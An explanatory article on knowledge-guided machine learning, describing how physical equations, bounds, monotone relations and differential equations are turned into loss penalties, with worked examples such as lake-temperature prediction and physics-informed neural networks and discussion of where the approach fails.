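# Knowledge-guided machine learning: physical laws and logic rules in the loss function, and when they fail to help

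## What it means to train a network with prior knowledge

Knowledge-guided machine learning methods train a neural network on both data and existing knowledge about the subject, such as a physical equation or a logical rule. The knowledge usually enters as an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, and this term grows when the network's outputs contradict the knowledge. Most of the work comes from science and engineering, where measurements are often few and expensive but theory is plentiful. Hydrologists use such networks to predict lake temperatures, and engineers use them to estimate how long a battery or a bearing will last.

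### The loss, and what the knowledge adds to it

A neural network is a function $f$ with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or a day's weather, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a category or a water temperature. Ordinary training uses $n$ examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$ and its correct output $y_i$, called the label. A chosen function $\ell$ measures how far each prediction $f(x_i)$ is from its label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these distances, called the loss.

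The weights start at random values. The computer then calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly. It moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process thousands of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, requires any term added to the loss to change by a small, computable amount when the weights change slightly. An expert's statement in plain English has no gradient, so someone has to rewrite it as a numerical term that meets this requirement.

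With that number in hand, the general objective is

$$\text{loss} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)}_{\text{data loss}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\sum_{j} k\big(x_j,\,f(x_j)\big)}_{\text{knowledge loss}}$$

Here $k$ is zero where the output agrees with the knowledge and grows with the disagreement. The whole second term is the penalty, and $\lambda$, the knowledge weight, sets how much it counts relative to the fit to the data. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, while a very large $\lambda$ makes the data hardly matter. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) includes one more term, a regulariser, which favours simple functions whatever the subject.

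The knowledge loss contains no label $y$. As von Rueden and colleagues point out, it depends only on the inputs and on the function the network has learned, so the sum over $j$ can include unlabelled inputs. This matters in practice when few inputs have labels. A lake, for example, has a depth and a weather record for every day of the year, but its water temperature may have been measured on only a handful of those days.

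Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, removed the data term from the loss and relied on a physical law alone. They filmed 65 throws of a pillow with a laptop webcam, 602 images in all, and trained a network to predict the pillow's height in each image without giving it any measured heights. For each set of five consecutive frames, they fitted a parabola with the curvature set by gravity to the five predicted heights. The loss was the distance between the predictions and that parabola. On images held back from training, the predictions had a correlation of 90.1% with heights marked by hand. A network trained on hand-marked heights reached 94.5%, and random output would have scored about 12%.

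The next experiment, in which the object was a person walking across the picture and the law was constant speed, went less smoothly. A network that gives the same position for every frame satisfies this law perfectly, since zero is a constant speed. Training always produced such a network unless the loss also included terms that rewarded variation in the outputs and kept them within a fixed range. With those terms, the correlation was 95.4%, compared with 80.5% for a network trained on labels, which had overfitted the 11 walks available. Every correct answer obeys the law, but some useless answers may too, and one can't tell how many from the formula for the loss.

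### Why knowledge should help

*Theory-guided Data Science* (Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues, 2016) sets out the usual argument for training with prior knowledge, which is statistical. A huge number of functions fit a few data points, and a flexible network can represent nearly all of them, so the function it learns depends heavily on which points were collected. This sensitivity is called variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and what the network learns on average. Simpler models have less variance but usually more bias. Prior knowledge seems to reduce variance without adding bias, because excluding the functions that break a known law leaves a set that differ less from one another and still include the true function, which obeys the law.

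Karpatne and colleagues cite Google Flu Trends as a warning against learning from data alone. It estimated doctor visits for influenza from search engine queries, and after a good start it overestimated them by more than a factor of two. The case shows that a correlation found in a few years of data can fail to hold in the next few. It is weaker as an argument for adding knowledge, because nobody had a law connecting influenza to search terms to add.

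Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, give a small case in which one can count the saving. Take a process with three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, whose effects on the result $y$ are simple except that the inputs may interact. To separate the effects, an experimenter needs $2^3 = 8$ runs, with each input at a high and a low setting. Now suppose theory shows that $x_3$ acts only through a known factor, so that

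$$y = \frac{x_3}{x_3 + p}\; f(x_1, x_2)$$

Only $f$ remains to be learned, and four runs are enough if the constant $p$ is also known. If it isn't, at least one more run is needed. The model should also predict well at untried values of $x_3$, as long as the mechanism behind the factor still governs the process. In this example the knowledge is built into the model's structure rather than added as a penalty, but it reduces the number of runs needed for the same reason.

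Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that if the factor is wrong, the model is biased and there is a limit to how well it can perform. The statistical argument depends on the same condition. Ruling out functions that violate the law keeps the true function only if the law holds for that function and for the quantities that the instruments measured.

It is hard to say in general how far practice has borne out the argument, and the best recent count covers only one area of engineering. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies that used physical knowledge to detect faults in machines or predict their remaining life. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional baselines. The methods are also meant to generalise better, give insight into causes and produce models that people can interpret,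 but the reviewers found too little evidence for some of these benefits. Even the finding on predictions calls for some caution, because researchers seldom publish a method that lost to its baseline.

### Kinds of knowledge, and where they enter

Von Rueden and colleagues found eight forms of knowledge in the literature, including simulation results, symmetries and direct feedback from people. Researchers usually build loss penalties from four of the eight.

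| Kind of knowledge | What it expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equation or inequality | A relation between quantities | Deeper water in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it |
| Differential equation | How a quantity changes in time or space | Heat creeps up the handle of a metal spoon in hot tea, as the heat equation describes |
| Logic rule | What must hold if something else holds | If an animal flies and lays eggs, it is a bird |
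| Knowledge graph | Named relations between entities | "Man wears shirt" |

The bird rule, a stock example in this literature, fails for houseflies, and everyday knowledge often has such exceptions. More formal statements are easier to build into a learning system, which gives physics an advantage. In the survey by von Rueden and colleagues, every differential equation came from the natural sciences, while logic rules came mostly from general knowledge of the world and from social sciences such as linguistics.

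The potential benefit also depends on how complete the knowledge is. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024), in *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*, place problems on a scale from perfect and complete knowledge to imperfect and partial knowledge. At the perfect end, the equations already determine the answer, and a network is useful because it may compute that answer faster than a conventional solver. Towards the other end, some terms are missing or approximate, and the aim is to predict real observations better than either the equations or the data could alone. A smaller $\lambda$ then lets the network fit the data more closely where they conflict with the theory.

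The loss is only one place to add prior knowledge. A simulator that embodies the physics can produce extra training examples. The network's structure can also reflect what is known. For example, a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, applies the same small filter at every position, which builds in the fact that a cat on the left of a picture would still be a cat on the right. Finally, a check on the network's output can discard or flag predictions that break known limits.

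Braun and colleagues explain the different consequences of these choices using the hypothesis space, the set of all functions that a given network could represent. Extra data leave this set unchanged but steer training towards the functions that fit them. A restrictive structure removes functions from the set. A penalty keeps every function but increases the loss for some, and a network can still learn one of these if it fits the data well enough or if training goes badly. Engineers therefore call a penalty a soft constraint, and call knowledge that the network cannot break a hard or built-in constraint. A last step that corrects the output, rather than only flagging it, also counts as built in.

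*Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) notes that knowledge built into a model's structure stays active while the robot is working, whereas a penalty on a physical equation operates only during training. A network trained with such a penalty therefore has nothing that enforces the law on new inputs.

Many projects combine several ways of adding prior knowledge. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar describe a network for lake temperatures that was trained first on the output of a physical simulator and then on real measurements, with a penalty for violating conservation of energy.

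### History and names

Weather forecasters have combined physical models with measurements since the 1950s, a practice called data assimilation. Similar work with neural networks began in earnest in the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a bioreactor, a vessel in which living cells make a product. They wrote equations from first principles for the part of the process they understood, and used a neural network to estimate the quantities that nobody could measure or derive. The hybrid needed far fewer training examples than a plain network and extrapolated much more accurately.

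The closest precursor of the penalty, *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992), is from the same year. It uses "hint" to mean a known property of the function to be learned. The method turns each hint into examples and trains the network on them alongside the ordinary ones. The emphasis on each hint follows a schedule, either fixed in advance or adjusted according to how well the network has learned that hint so far. Tuning $\lambda$ today involves much the same decision. Other researchers in the 1990s translated logical rules directly into neurons and connections, then refined the result by training.

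*Theory-guided Data Science*, which first circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2017, brought scattered work of this sort into one programme. Karpatne and colleagues proposed that scientists should judge a model by its consistency with theory as well as by its accuracy and simplicity. They sorted the ways of achieving this into five themes, from the design of the model to the correction of its outputs. In 2019, a survey by von Rueden and colleagues extended the subject beyond science and classified methods by the source of the knowledge, its form, and where it enters. Interest was rising quickly by then. In *Integrating Scientific Knowledge with Machine Learning for Engineering and Environmental Systems*, Willard, Jia and colleagues (2020) searched a publication database for "physics-informed ML" and found 2 publications for 2017 and 63 for 2020. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*,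 a 2026 overview by Karpatne, Jia and Kumar, two of whom worked on the original paper, still lists imperfect knowledge and the lack of standard benchmarks among the open problems.

The terms in this field are used inconsistently. "Informed machine learning" is the broadest, since it covers any prior knowledge that is separate from the data. Within it, Braun and colleagues use "theory-guided" for methods that draw on scientific knowledge and "physics-informed" for those that draw on physics. Willard and colleagues use "physics-guided" for scientific knowledge of any kind, while *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* uses "physics-guided" only for knowledge that acts on the data or inputs, "physics-encoded" for knowledge in the network's structure and "physics-informed" for knowledge in the loss. Chemical engineers say "hybrid modelling" and control engineers say "grey-box". "Physics-informed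 neural network", or PINN, is a narrower term for a network that represents the solution of a differential equation and whose training loss penalises failure to satisfy that equation. "Knowledge-guided" is the later name for the theory-guided programme, and it suits rules and graphs as well as equations.

The term "neurosymbolic" comes from a different community, which set out to combine neural networks with formal logic. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe that this community and the physics community developed largely in parallel and arrived at the same pattern of putting knowledge either in the architecture or in a penalty. The comparison is fair for the loss function, because a conservation law and a logic rule, though written differently, are each converted into a number that is zero when the outputs comply.

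The steps are also much the same under every name. The first is to rewrite the knowledge as a penalty, and the method differs for an inequality, a differential equation, a logic rule and a graph. The second is to decide how strictly to enforce the knowledge, either by choosing the penalty's weight $\lambda$ or by building the knowledge into the network. The third is to check the training run, because the loss can be low even when the solution is wrong, the network satisfies a rule for the wrong reason, or the law itself is false. The last is to train the same network without the knowledge and see whether it does any worse. For some subjects, such as protests and armed conflicts, no expert can supply a usable law, so the work has to start from something else.

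## Turning algebraic equations, bounds and monotone relations into penalties

The easiest knowledge to add to a loss is a direct relation between quantities. Some relations are equations, such as the rule that the shares of a mixture add up to one. Others are bounds, such as the rule that a concentration can't be negative. In a monotone relation, one quantity never falls as another rises.

Write $\hat y$ for the network's output and $z$ for any other known quantities. An equation, rearranged so that one side is zero, becomes a squared term, and an inequality becomes a term that counts only violations:

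$$g(\hat y, z) = 0 \;\longrightarrow\; g(\hat y, z)^2 \qquad\qquad h(\hat y, z) \le 0 \;\longrightarrow\; \max\big(0,\, h(\hat y, z)\big)$$

The residual is the value of $g$ for a given output. If a network predicts shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, they add up to 1.1, so the residual is 0.1 and the penalty is its square, 0.01. Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling when the loss adds them up. For the inequality, suppose a quantity can't exceed 100, so $h = \hat y - 100$. The penalty $\max(0, h)$, also called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is 3 for a prediction of 103 and zero for predictions of 40 and 99.

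The slope of $g^2$ shrinks with the residual $g$, so a small violation usually remains if the measurements conflict with the equation. But the slope of $\max(0, h)$ stays constant until the violation is gone, so a large enough weight $\lambda$ can remove it completely.

A monotone relation is a collection of inequalities. If $y$ should never fall as $x$ rises, then for any two inputs $x_a < x_b$ the penalty is $\max(0, \hat y_a - \hat y_b)$. We can also penalise the slope directly with $\max(0, -\partial f/\partial x)$, since the software that trains networks can compute this derivative.

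### Equations with unknown constants

Many equations contain constants that nobody has measured. In Stewart and Ermon's pillow experiment, gravity fixed the curvature of the path, but the starting height and speed differed from throw to throw. They fitted both to the network's predictions by least squares, which has an exact formula, so the network could still be trained by gradient descent.

This loss needed no extra terms to rule out a constant answer, because five equal heights lie on a straight line, which lacks the curvature of free fall and so has a loss above zero.

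A walking person's constant speed could be zero, so a model could satisfy the constraint by giving the same output every time. Stewart and Ermon prevented this with two terms. The first subtracted 0.6 times the standard deviation of the outputs from the loss, which rewarded variation. This reward alone has no limit, because stretching the outputs keeps the speed constant and always lowers the loss. The second term was therefore a bound penalty on outputs outside the range from 0 to 10, with a weight of 0.8.

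Stewart and Ermon's third experiment used the logical rule that Mario appeared in every image that contained Peach, in a set of images of video-game characters. Two networks had to learn to detect these characters from that rule alone, but reporting both characters in every image satisfies it. Stewart and Ermon therefore added three terms to the loss, which favoured answers that stayed the same when the image was mirrored, varied from image to image, and covered different combinations of characters. They also made each network base its answer on one small region of the image. The trained networks described all 128 test images correctly, and learning failed if any of the three terms was missing. Designing such terms offsets some of the work saved on labelling, but that design work doesn't grow with the number of images.

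### Several bounds at once

Real projects often combine several penalties. *Physics-Informed and Hybrid Machine Learning in Additive Manufacturing* (Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan, 2026; first published in a journal in 2020) used five for 3D-printed plastic parts. The printer lays molten filaments side by side, and neighbouring ones fuse. For each part $i$, the network predicts the width $d_i$ of the neck that joins the filaments, scaled to a maximum of 1, and the porosity $p_i$, the share of empty space.

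| What is known | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The neck width can't be negative | $\max(0, -d_i)$ |
| The neck width can't exceed 1 | $\max(0, d_i - 1)$ |
| The porosity can't be negative | $\max(0, -p_i)$ |
| Fusing only reduces the porosity from its initial value $p_{0,i}$ | $\max(0, p_i - p_{0,i})$ |
| Stronger parts have wider necks | $\max(0, \Delta_i)$ |

The last penalty compares parts with one another. A formula converts each predicted porosity into a tensile strength, and the computer lists the predicted neck widths from the weakest part to the strongest. It then sorts the same widths by size and subtracts the first list from the second to get $\Delta_i$. Suppose the widths in order of strength are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The sorted list is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the differences are 0, −0.1 and 0.1, and the average penalty is about 0.03. Sorting avoids comparing every pair of parts. But each of the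 five penalties has its own weight, so there are five values of $\lambda$ to choose.

### The lake-temperature study

*Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known example of a monotone penalty. Its network predicts a lake's water temperature at any depth on any day. Ecologists want these predictions because temperature affects fish growth and the spread of harmful algae.

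Denser water sinks, so density shouldn't decrease with depth. The network predicts temperature rather than density, but a standard formula converts a temperature $Y$ in °C into a density $\rho$ in kg/m³:

$$\rho = 1000 \times \left(1 - \frac{(Y + 288.9414)\,(Y - 3.9863)^2}{508929.2\,(Y + 68.12963)}\right)$$

Water is densest at about 4 °C, so the simpler rule that temperature must fall with depth would be wrong in winter, when water near 0 °C floats above water at 4 °C. Converting temperature to density makes one rule work in every season.

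Suppose the network predicts 12 °C at a depth of 5 m and 14 °C at 6 m. The formula gives densities of 999.526 and 999.273 kg/m³. The upper water is denser by 0.253 kg/m³, and this difference is the violation. If the two temperatures were the other way round, the violation would be zero. Let $\hat\rho_{k,m}$ be the predicted density at the $k$-th depth, counting down from the surface, on day $m$. With $K$ depths and $M$ days, the full penalty is the average violation over all days and all pairs of neighbouring depths:

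$$\frac{1}{M\,(K-1)} \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max\big(0,\; \hat\rho_{k,m} - \hat\rho_{k+1,m}\big)$$

The penalty has much less effect on cold water, because density changes slowly near 4 °C. Predicting 5 °C water above 7 °C water violates the density constraint by only 0.06 kg/m³, while predicting 22 °C water above 24 °C water violates it by 0.47 kg/m³, even though the temperature difference is 2 °C in both cases.

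Karpatne and colleagues tested the method on Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota, with 7,072 temperature measurements, and Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, with 13,543. The records run from the early 1980s to about the end of 2015. For each lake they trained on 3,000 measurements from the two ends of the record and tested on the middle. The penalty needs no measurements, so they computed it at half-metre depth steps on 13,058 dates, giving about 300,000 points for Mille Lacs and 660,000 for Mendota. They set $\lambda$ to the ratio of the spread of squared temperatures to the spread of densities, which put the two parts of the loss on a similar scale.

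The inputs were the depth, the day of the year and nine weather variables. The full model also received the temperature predicted by the General Lake Model, a physical simulator. The researchers also trained a network with the simulator's output but no penalty, to separate the effect of the extra input from that of the penalty. The errors below are root mean squared errors on the test measurements, with network results averaged over 50 random starts. The last column gives the share of days on which predicted density decreased with depth.

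| Model | Error, Mille Lacs (°C) | Error, Mendota (°C) | Inconsistent days, Mille Lacs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, calibrated to the lake | 1.69 | 2.77 | almost none |
| Plain network | 1.18 | 2.07 | about 73% |
| Network with simulator output | below 1.18 | 1.93 | about 72% |
| Network with simulator output and penalty | 0.73 | 1.79 | almost none |

Two other standard methods, a support vector machine and boosted regression trees, had larger errors at Mille Lacs than the simulator and broke the density rule on more than 80% of days.

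The penalty improved consistency much more than accuracy. At Mendota it lowered the error from 1.93 to 1.79 °C, but the network without the penalty already had most of the advantage over the simulator. With only 800 training measurements from Mille Lacs, the networks with and without the penalty had similar errors, though the penalised network's predictions still satisfied the rule.

Consistency matters because the test error covers only depths where someone took a measurement. On 2 October 2012, Mille Lacs had measurements at three depths, and the network without the penalty came reasonably close to all three. Below 6 m, however, its predicted density began to fall, which no measurement could reveal, whereas the penalty covered those depths too.

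The researchers counted violations on the same grid of dates and depths where they had applied the penalty during training. The near-zero share of inconsistent days therefore shows that training removed the violations there, but it is weaker evidence that predictions would be consistent for another lake or a later year. Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty in Lake Temperature*, later built the density rule into the network's structure to keep predictions consistent under Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by running the network many times with random parts switched off.

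### Scarce and noisy data

In the lake study the measurements were limited but mostly trustworthy. Muralidhar, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Prior Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether penalties also help when many of the labels are wrong. They began with a range penalty. If an expert expects $y$ to lie between $y_l$ and $y_u$, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \Big[\max(0,\, y_l - \hat y_i) + \max(0,\, \hat y_i - y_u)\Big]$$

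Researchers have also used a range penalty to forecast protests, where they have no law to write down.

The data came from a known function of two inputs, one averaging 5 and the other 20. To create bad labels, Muralidhar and colleagues swapped the inputs in 10% to 50% of the rows before calculating the output, which moved a typical value from about 830 to about 450. The permitted range was within one standard deviation of the clean data's mean, or roughly 750 to 910. With the penalty, the network's error was 14.7% lower on average than without it. When they held the share of bad rows at 30% and varied the amount of training data, the average reduction was 23%.

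The test favoured the penalty because every value in the test set lay inside the range. A range of one standard deviation excludes about a third of correct values when they follow a bell curve, so the penalty should distort some good predictions, but this experiment couldn't detect that harm.

Their second dataset concerned how much oxygen dissolves in seawater. A float in the North Atlantic had recorded temperature, salinity and pressure, and a formula supplied the oxygen values. The researchers recalculated these values at pressures 5 and 10 decibars higher. Solubility rises with pressure, so the penalty applied whenever a network predicted a lower value at the higher pressure. They corrupted the labels by swapping values between pressure levels. With a clean validation set used to choose the best version of each network, the penalty reduced the error by 8% when 10% of the labels were bad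 and by 17% when half were. With a noisy validation set, the reductions were 2% and 9%. A network with rules for pressure, temperature and salinity did better than one with the pressure rule alone.

The average improvement across all experiments was 19.5%. The pattern is plausible, since a rule should matter more when the labels are less reliable. But the corruption consisted of exactly the violations that the penalty discourages. A sensor that read 10% too high at every pressure would preserve the order, so the penalty would not correct its error. Muralidhar and colleagues also chose $\lambda = 1$ from a plot of test errors at five settings, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they would be on fresh data.

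A more recent method, *DIM* (2025), measures departures from monotonicity against a straight line fitted to the trend instead of comparing pairs of predictions. It reduced mean squared error by up to 30%, with the largest gains in deeper networks and on real data. But linearity is a stronger assumption than monotonicity, because a curve can rise everywhere and still be far from straight.

### Approximate values in regions

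Experts often know roughly what a system does without having an equation or even a strict bound. For example, an engineer may know that a heavy piston takes about half a second to complete a cycle, but have exact measurements only for light ones. *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (Dai, Pedrycz and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of knowledge into a penalty. A landmark pairs a region of inputs with an approximate range of outputs. Both have soft edges, so an input can belong to a region to any degree from 0 to 1.

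For landmark $i$, let $A_i(x)$ be the degree to which input $x$ belongs to the region, and let $c_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the centre and width of the output range. The match between a prediction and the range is

$$B_i(\hat y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat y - c_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

and the penalty at $x$ is

$$\sum_i A_i(x)\,\big(1 - s_i\, B_i(\hat y)\big)^2$$

The number $s_i$ is smaller for wider ranges, so vague landmarks count for less. If two landmarks with similar output ranges cover the same input, the penalty is lowest between their centres. If the ranges are far apart, it favours the more specific landmark or the one whose region fits the input better. The method computes the penalty at 20,000 points across the whole input domain, including places without measurements.

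In the first test, the network predicted the concentration of a pollutant in a simulated chemical spill. It had 1,000 measurements from a small window of space and time, and 40 landmarks covered the rest. Over four different windows, the landmarks reduced the error across the full domain by 4% to 25% compared with training on the measurements alone. In the second test, on the cycle time of a piston, the reduction was 32% to 48%.

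The spill results are weaker than those percentages make them look. A model that always predicts the average concentration has an error of 7.06. The networks had errors of 7.30 to 8.29 without landmarks and 6.09 to 7.51 with them. In two of the four windows, the constant prediction was still better than the network with landmarks.

The landmarks helped most in a spill window where the concentration was nearly flat, so the measurements contained little information about the source of the pollution. Dai and colleagues checked whether the gain there came from the landmarks or just from exposure to inputs across the whole domain. A network retrained on its own predictions at those inputs improved by 8.2%, compared with 26.5% for a network trained with the landmarks. A simplified penalty without the tuned region widths and the factor $s_i$ kept 93% of the gain in this window and 84% in one piston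 window, so most of the benefit came from having approximate values at all.

Even after the researchers randomly shifted or deleted some of the landmarks, the method still beat training on measurements alone in 35 of 36 cases. Shifting the output ranges hurt performance the most. Unlike these random errors, an expert's mistakes may all lie in the same direction. The landmarks also came from 20,000 simulated input–output pairs, so the experiments don't show how well a person could write them down from experience.

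### The average response to one input

Sometimes an expert knows the shape of one input's effect but not how it combines with the others. Concrete gets stronger with age, for instance, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly as a logarithm. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, apply such knowledge to the network's average response, known as its partial dependence. To find the partial dependence at an age of 28 days, the computer sets the age to 28 in every training example, leaves the ingredients unchanged, and averages the predictions:

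$$\text{PD}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(a,\; \text{ingredients}_i\big)$$

The penalty is the squared difference between this average and the expected curve, averaged over a set of ages $a_j$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big(\text{PD}(a_j) - \big(\phi_0 \ln a_j + \phi_1\big)\Big)^2$$

The expert supplies only the logarithm. Training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the constants $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$.

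Claes and colleagues trained on 100, 50 or 25 samples from a public dataset of 1,030 concrete samples. The penalty reduced prediction error compared with ordinary training, most clearly with the smallest sets, but made no difference with 100 samples.

In a harder test, where the training samples were at most 15 days old and the test samples were older, the choice of ages $a_j$ now made a large difference. The error stayed close to its level in the easier test when the ages were spread evenly over the full range. With only the ages found in the training data, the penalised network did no better than an ordinary one, and with the smallest sets it did worse. The same happened in predicting the acidity of lakes and rivers from a dataset of about a million water basins, with training at low alkalinity and testing at high alkalinity. Even a square root in place of the logarithm helped on older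 concrete, but not within the range of the training data.

In experiments on artificial data, adding this kind of knowledge helped when it was hard to learn from the examples alone. In one problem, where a complicated curve multiplied the effect of another input, penalised networks trained on 50 examples matched or beat an ordinary network trained on 300. In another, the known effect was linear, and the penalty made almost no difference because the ordinary network had already learned the effect from 50 examples.

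The method is slower than ordinary training because each value of the partial dependence requires a prediction for every training example. It also constrains only the average response. If some mixes gained strength with age much too fast and others much too slowly, the errors could cancel and leave the average on the expected curve. Claes and colleagues suggest applying the penalty to each example's response curve instead, but they haven't yet tested this.

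## Turning differential equations into penalties

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. For example, $u' = -u$ describes anything that shrinks at a rate equal to its present size. Like the slope penalty for monotone relations, a penalty for such a law needs the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time as inputs and returns the value of the unknown quantity there. A 2019 paper by Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis made the method popular.

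### Building the loss

Take a thin metal rod with both ends in ice water. Its temperature $u(x,t)$ at position $x$ and time $t$ obeys the heat equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \kappa\, \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. The second derivative is the curvature of the temperature profile. It is negative at a hot spot, so the hot spot cools.

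Let $\hat u(x,t)$ be the network's output. Moving everything to one side gives the residual,

$$r(x,t) = \frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial t} - \kappa\, \frac{\partial^2 \hat u}{\partial x^2}$$

which is zero everywhere for an exact solution. The computer evaluates it at chosen points in space and time, called collocation points. They need no measurements, so thousands of them cost only computing time.

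Many functions satisfy the heat equation, including a temperature of zero everywhere. To single out one of them, we also need the temperature at the two ends (the boundary condition) and along the rod at the start (the initial condition). Each adds a squared error to the loss, as do any thermometer readings:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_i (\hat u_i - u_i)^2}_{\text{measurements}} + \lambda_r \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_j r(x_j,t_j)^2}_{\text{equation}} + \lambda_b \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_k (\hat u_k - g_k)^2}_{\text{boundary}} + \lambda_0 \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_l (\hat u_l - h_l)^2}_{\text{start}}$$

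Here $g_k$ and $h_l$ are the known temperatures at the ends and at the start. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this weighted sum as the basic template that most variants modify.

Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule through the network one layer at a time. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Tahimi, 2026) works through the arithmetic for the equation $u' = -u$ with $u(0) = 1$ and a network of 22 weights. One neuron computes $\tanh(0.8t - 0.2)$, where $\tanh$ is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. At $t = 0.5$, its value is $\tanh(0.2) = 0.197$. The slope of $\tanh$ is $1 - \tanh^2$, so the neuron's value changes with time at a rate of $0.8 \times (1 - 0.197^2) = 0.769$. Later layers combine both numbers in the same way, and the last layer returns the network's output and its derivative with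 respect to time.

Before training, this network returns 0.177 at $t = 0.5$, with a derivative of 0.551, so the residual is their sum, 0.728. At $t = 0$ the output is −0.121 when it should be 1. Tahimi uses a single collocation point and a weight of 10 on the initial condition, so the loss is $0.728^2 + 10 \times 1.121^2 \approx 13.1$. After full training by gradient descent, the relative error was about 0.04%, although the only true solution value the network received was the initial one.

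The heat equation contains a second derivative in space, which restricts the choice of activation function. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the network can't represent the curvature in the equation. PINNs therefore use smooth activation functions such as $\tanh$.

### A case worked by hand

We can replace the network with a function so simple that the training takes two lines. For $u' = -u$ and $u(0) = 1$, try the straight line $\hat u = 1 + at$. It already equals 1 at the start, so the loss needs no term for the initial condition. The derivative is $a$, and the residual is

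$$r(t) = \hat u' + \hat u = 1 + a(1 + t)$$

At the collocation points $t = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$, the residuals are $1 + a$, $1 + 1.5a$ and $1 + 2a$. The sum of their squares is smallest when its derivative with respect to $a$ is zero, so $4.5 + 7.25a = 0$ and $a \approx -0.62$. The exact solution is $e^{-t}$.

| $t$ | Line | Exact solution | Residual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.379 | 0.000 |
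| 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.607 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.368 | −0.241 | 0.011 |

The residual is smallest at the mid-point, where the error is largest. Subtracting $u' + u = 0$ from $\hat u' + \hat u = r$ shows that the error $e = \hat u - u$ satisfies $e' = -e + r$, so the error at any moment depends on all the residuals before it. The residuals are positive until about $t = 0.6$ and push the line above the true curve. After that they are negative and help to bring it back, so the good value at $t = 1$ is partly luck.

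More collocation points hardly help. Even if we average the squared residual over every moment from 0 to 1, $a$ only moves to −0.643, and the mid-point error is still 0.072, because a straight line can't follow a curved solution. Adding a quadratic term, so that $\hat u = 1 + at + bt^2$, reduces the mid-point error to 0.010 with the same three points. The average squared residual at those points drops from 0.069 to 0.0014, but the error at $t = 1$ rises slightly, from 0.011 to 0.016.

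A lower loss therefore does not guarantee a smaller error where accuracy matters. The two are at least loosely linked in this example, but a PINN can also have a low loss and a thoroughly wrong solution.

### Forward and inverse problems

In a forward problem, the equation, its coefficients and the conditions at the edges are known, and only the solution is unknown. A PINN can find it without dividing space into a grid. But standard numerical solvers use the same information, and people have refined them for decades. A PINN also solves only one case, so a rod with a different starting temperature needs a new training run. Neural operators, another family of networks, learn to map many such cases to their solutions, but they usually need solved examples to train on.

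In an inverse problem, part of the equation is unknown, but some measurements of the solution exist. If nobody has measured $\kappa$ for the rod, the computer can adjust it along with the network's weights. The measurements are needed because the equation alone may not determine the unknown value. For example, if $u' = -\kappa u$ and $u(0) = 1$, then $e^{-\kappa t}$ has a residual of zero for every $\kappa$. A single reading of $u(1) = 0.5$ is enough to determine $\kappa$, since $e^{-\kappa} = 0.5$ gives $\kappa \approx 0.69$.

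*Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Infer the Perpendicular Energy Conductivity* (2026) uses this approach for stellarators, fusion devices that hold hot plasma in a twisted magnetic field, where measurements are often scarce. If the unknown varies from place to place, a second network can represent it. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning On Polar Ice* (2024) describes such a pair of networks for Antarctic ice shelves. One fitted the observed speed and thickness of the ice, while the other inferred its viscosity. The fit was close, but the inferred viscosity could only be checked indirectly because there were no measurements of it.

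Inverse problems are the stronger use of PINNs because one training run combines the measurements with the equation, and each supplies information the other lacks. The usual alternative, the adjoint method, starts from a guess at the unknown and solves the equation numerically. A backward calculation is then used to adjust the guess to fit the measurements better, and the cycle repeats. Someone has to derive and program that backward calculation for each solver, whereas a PINN needs only the residual.

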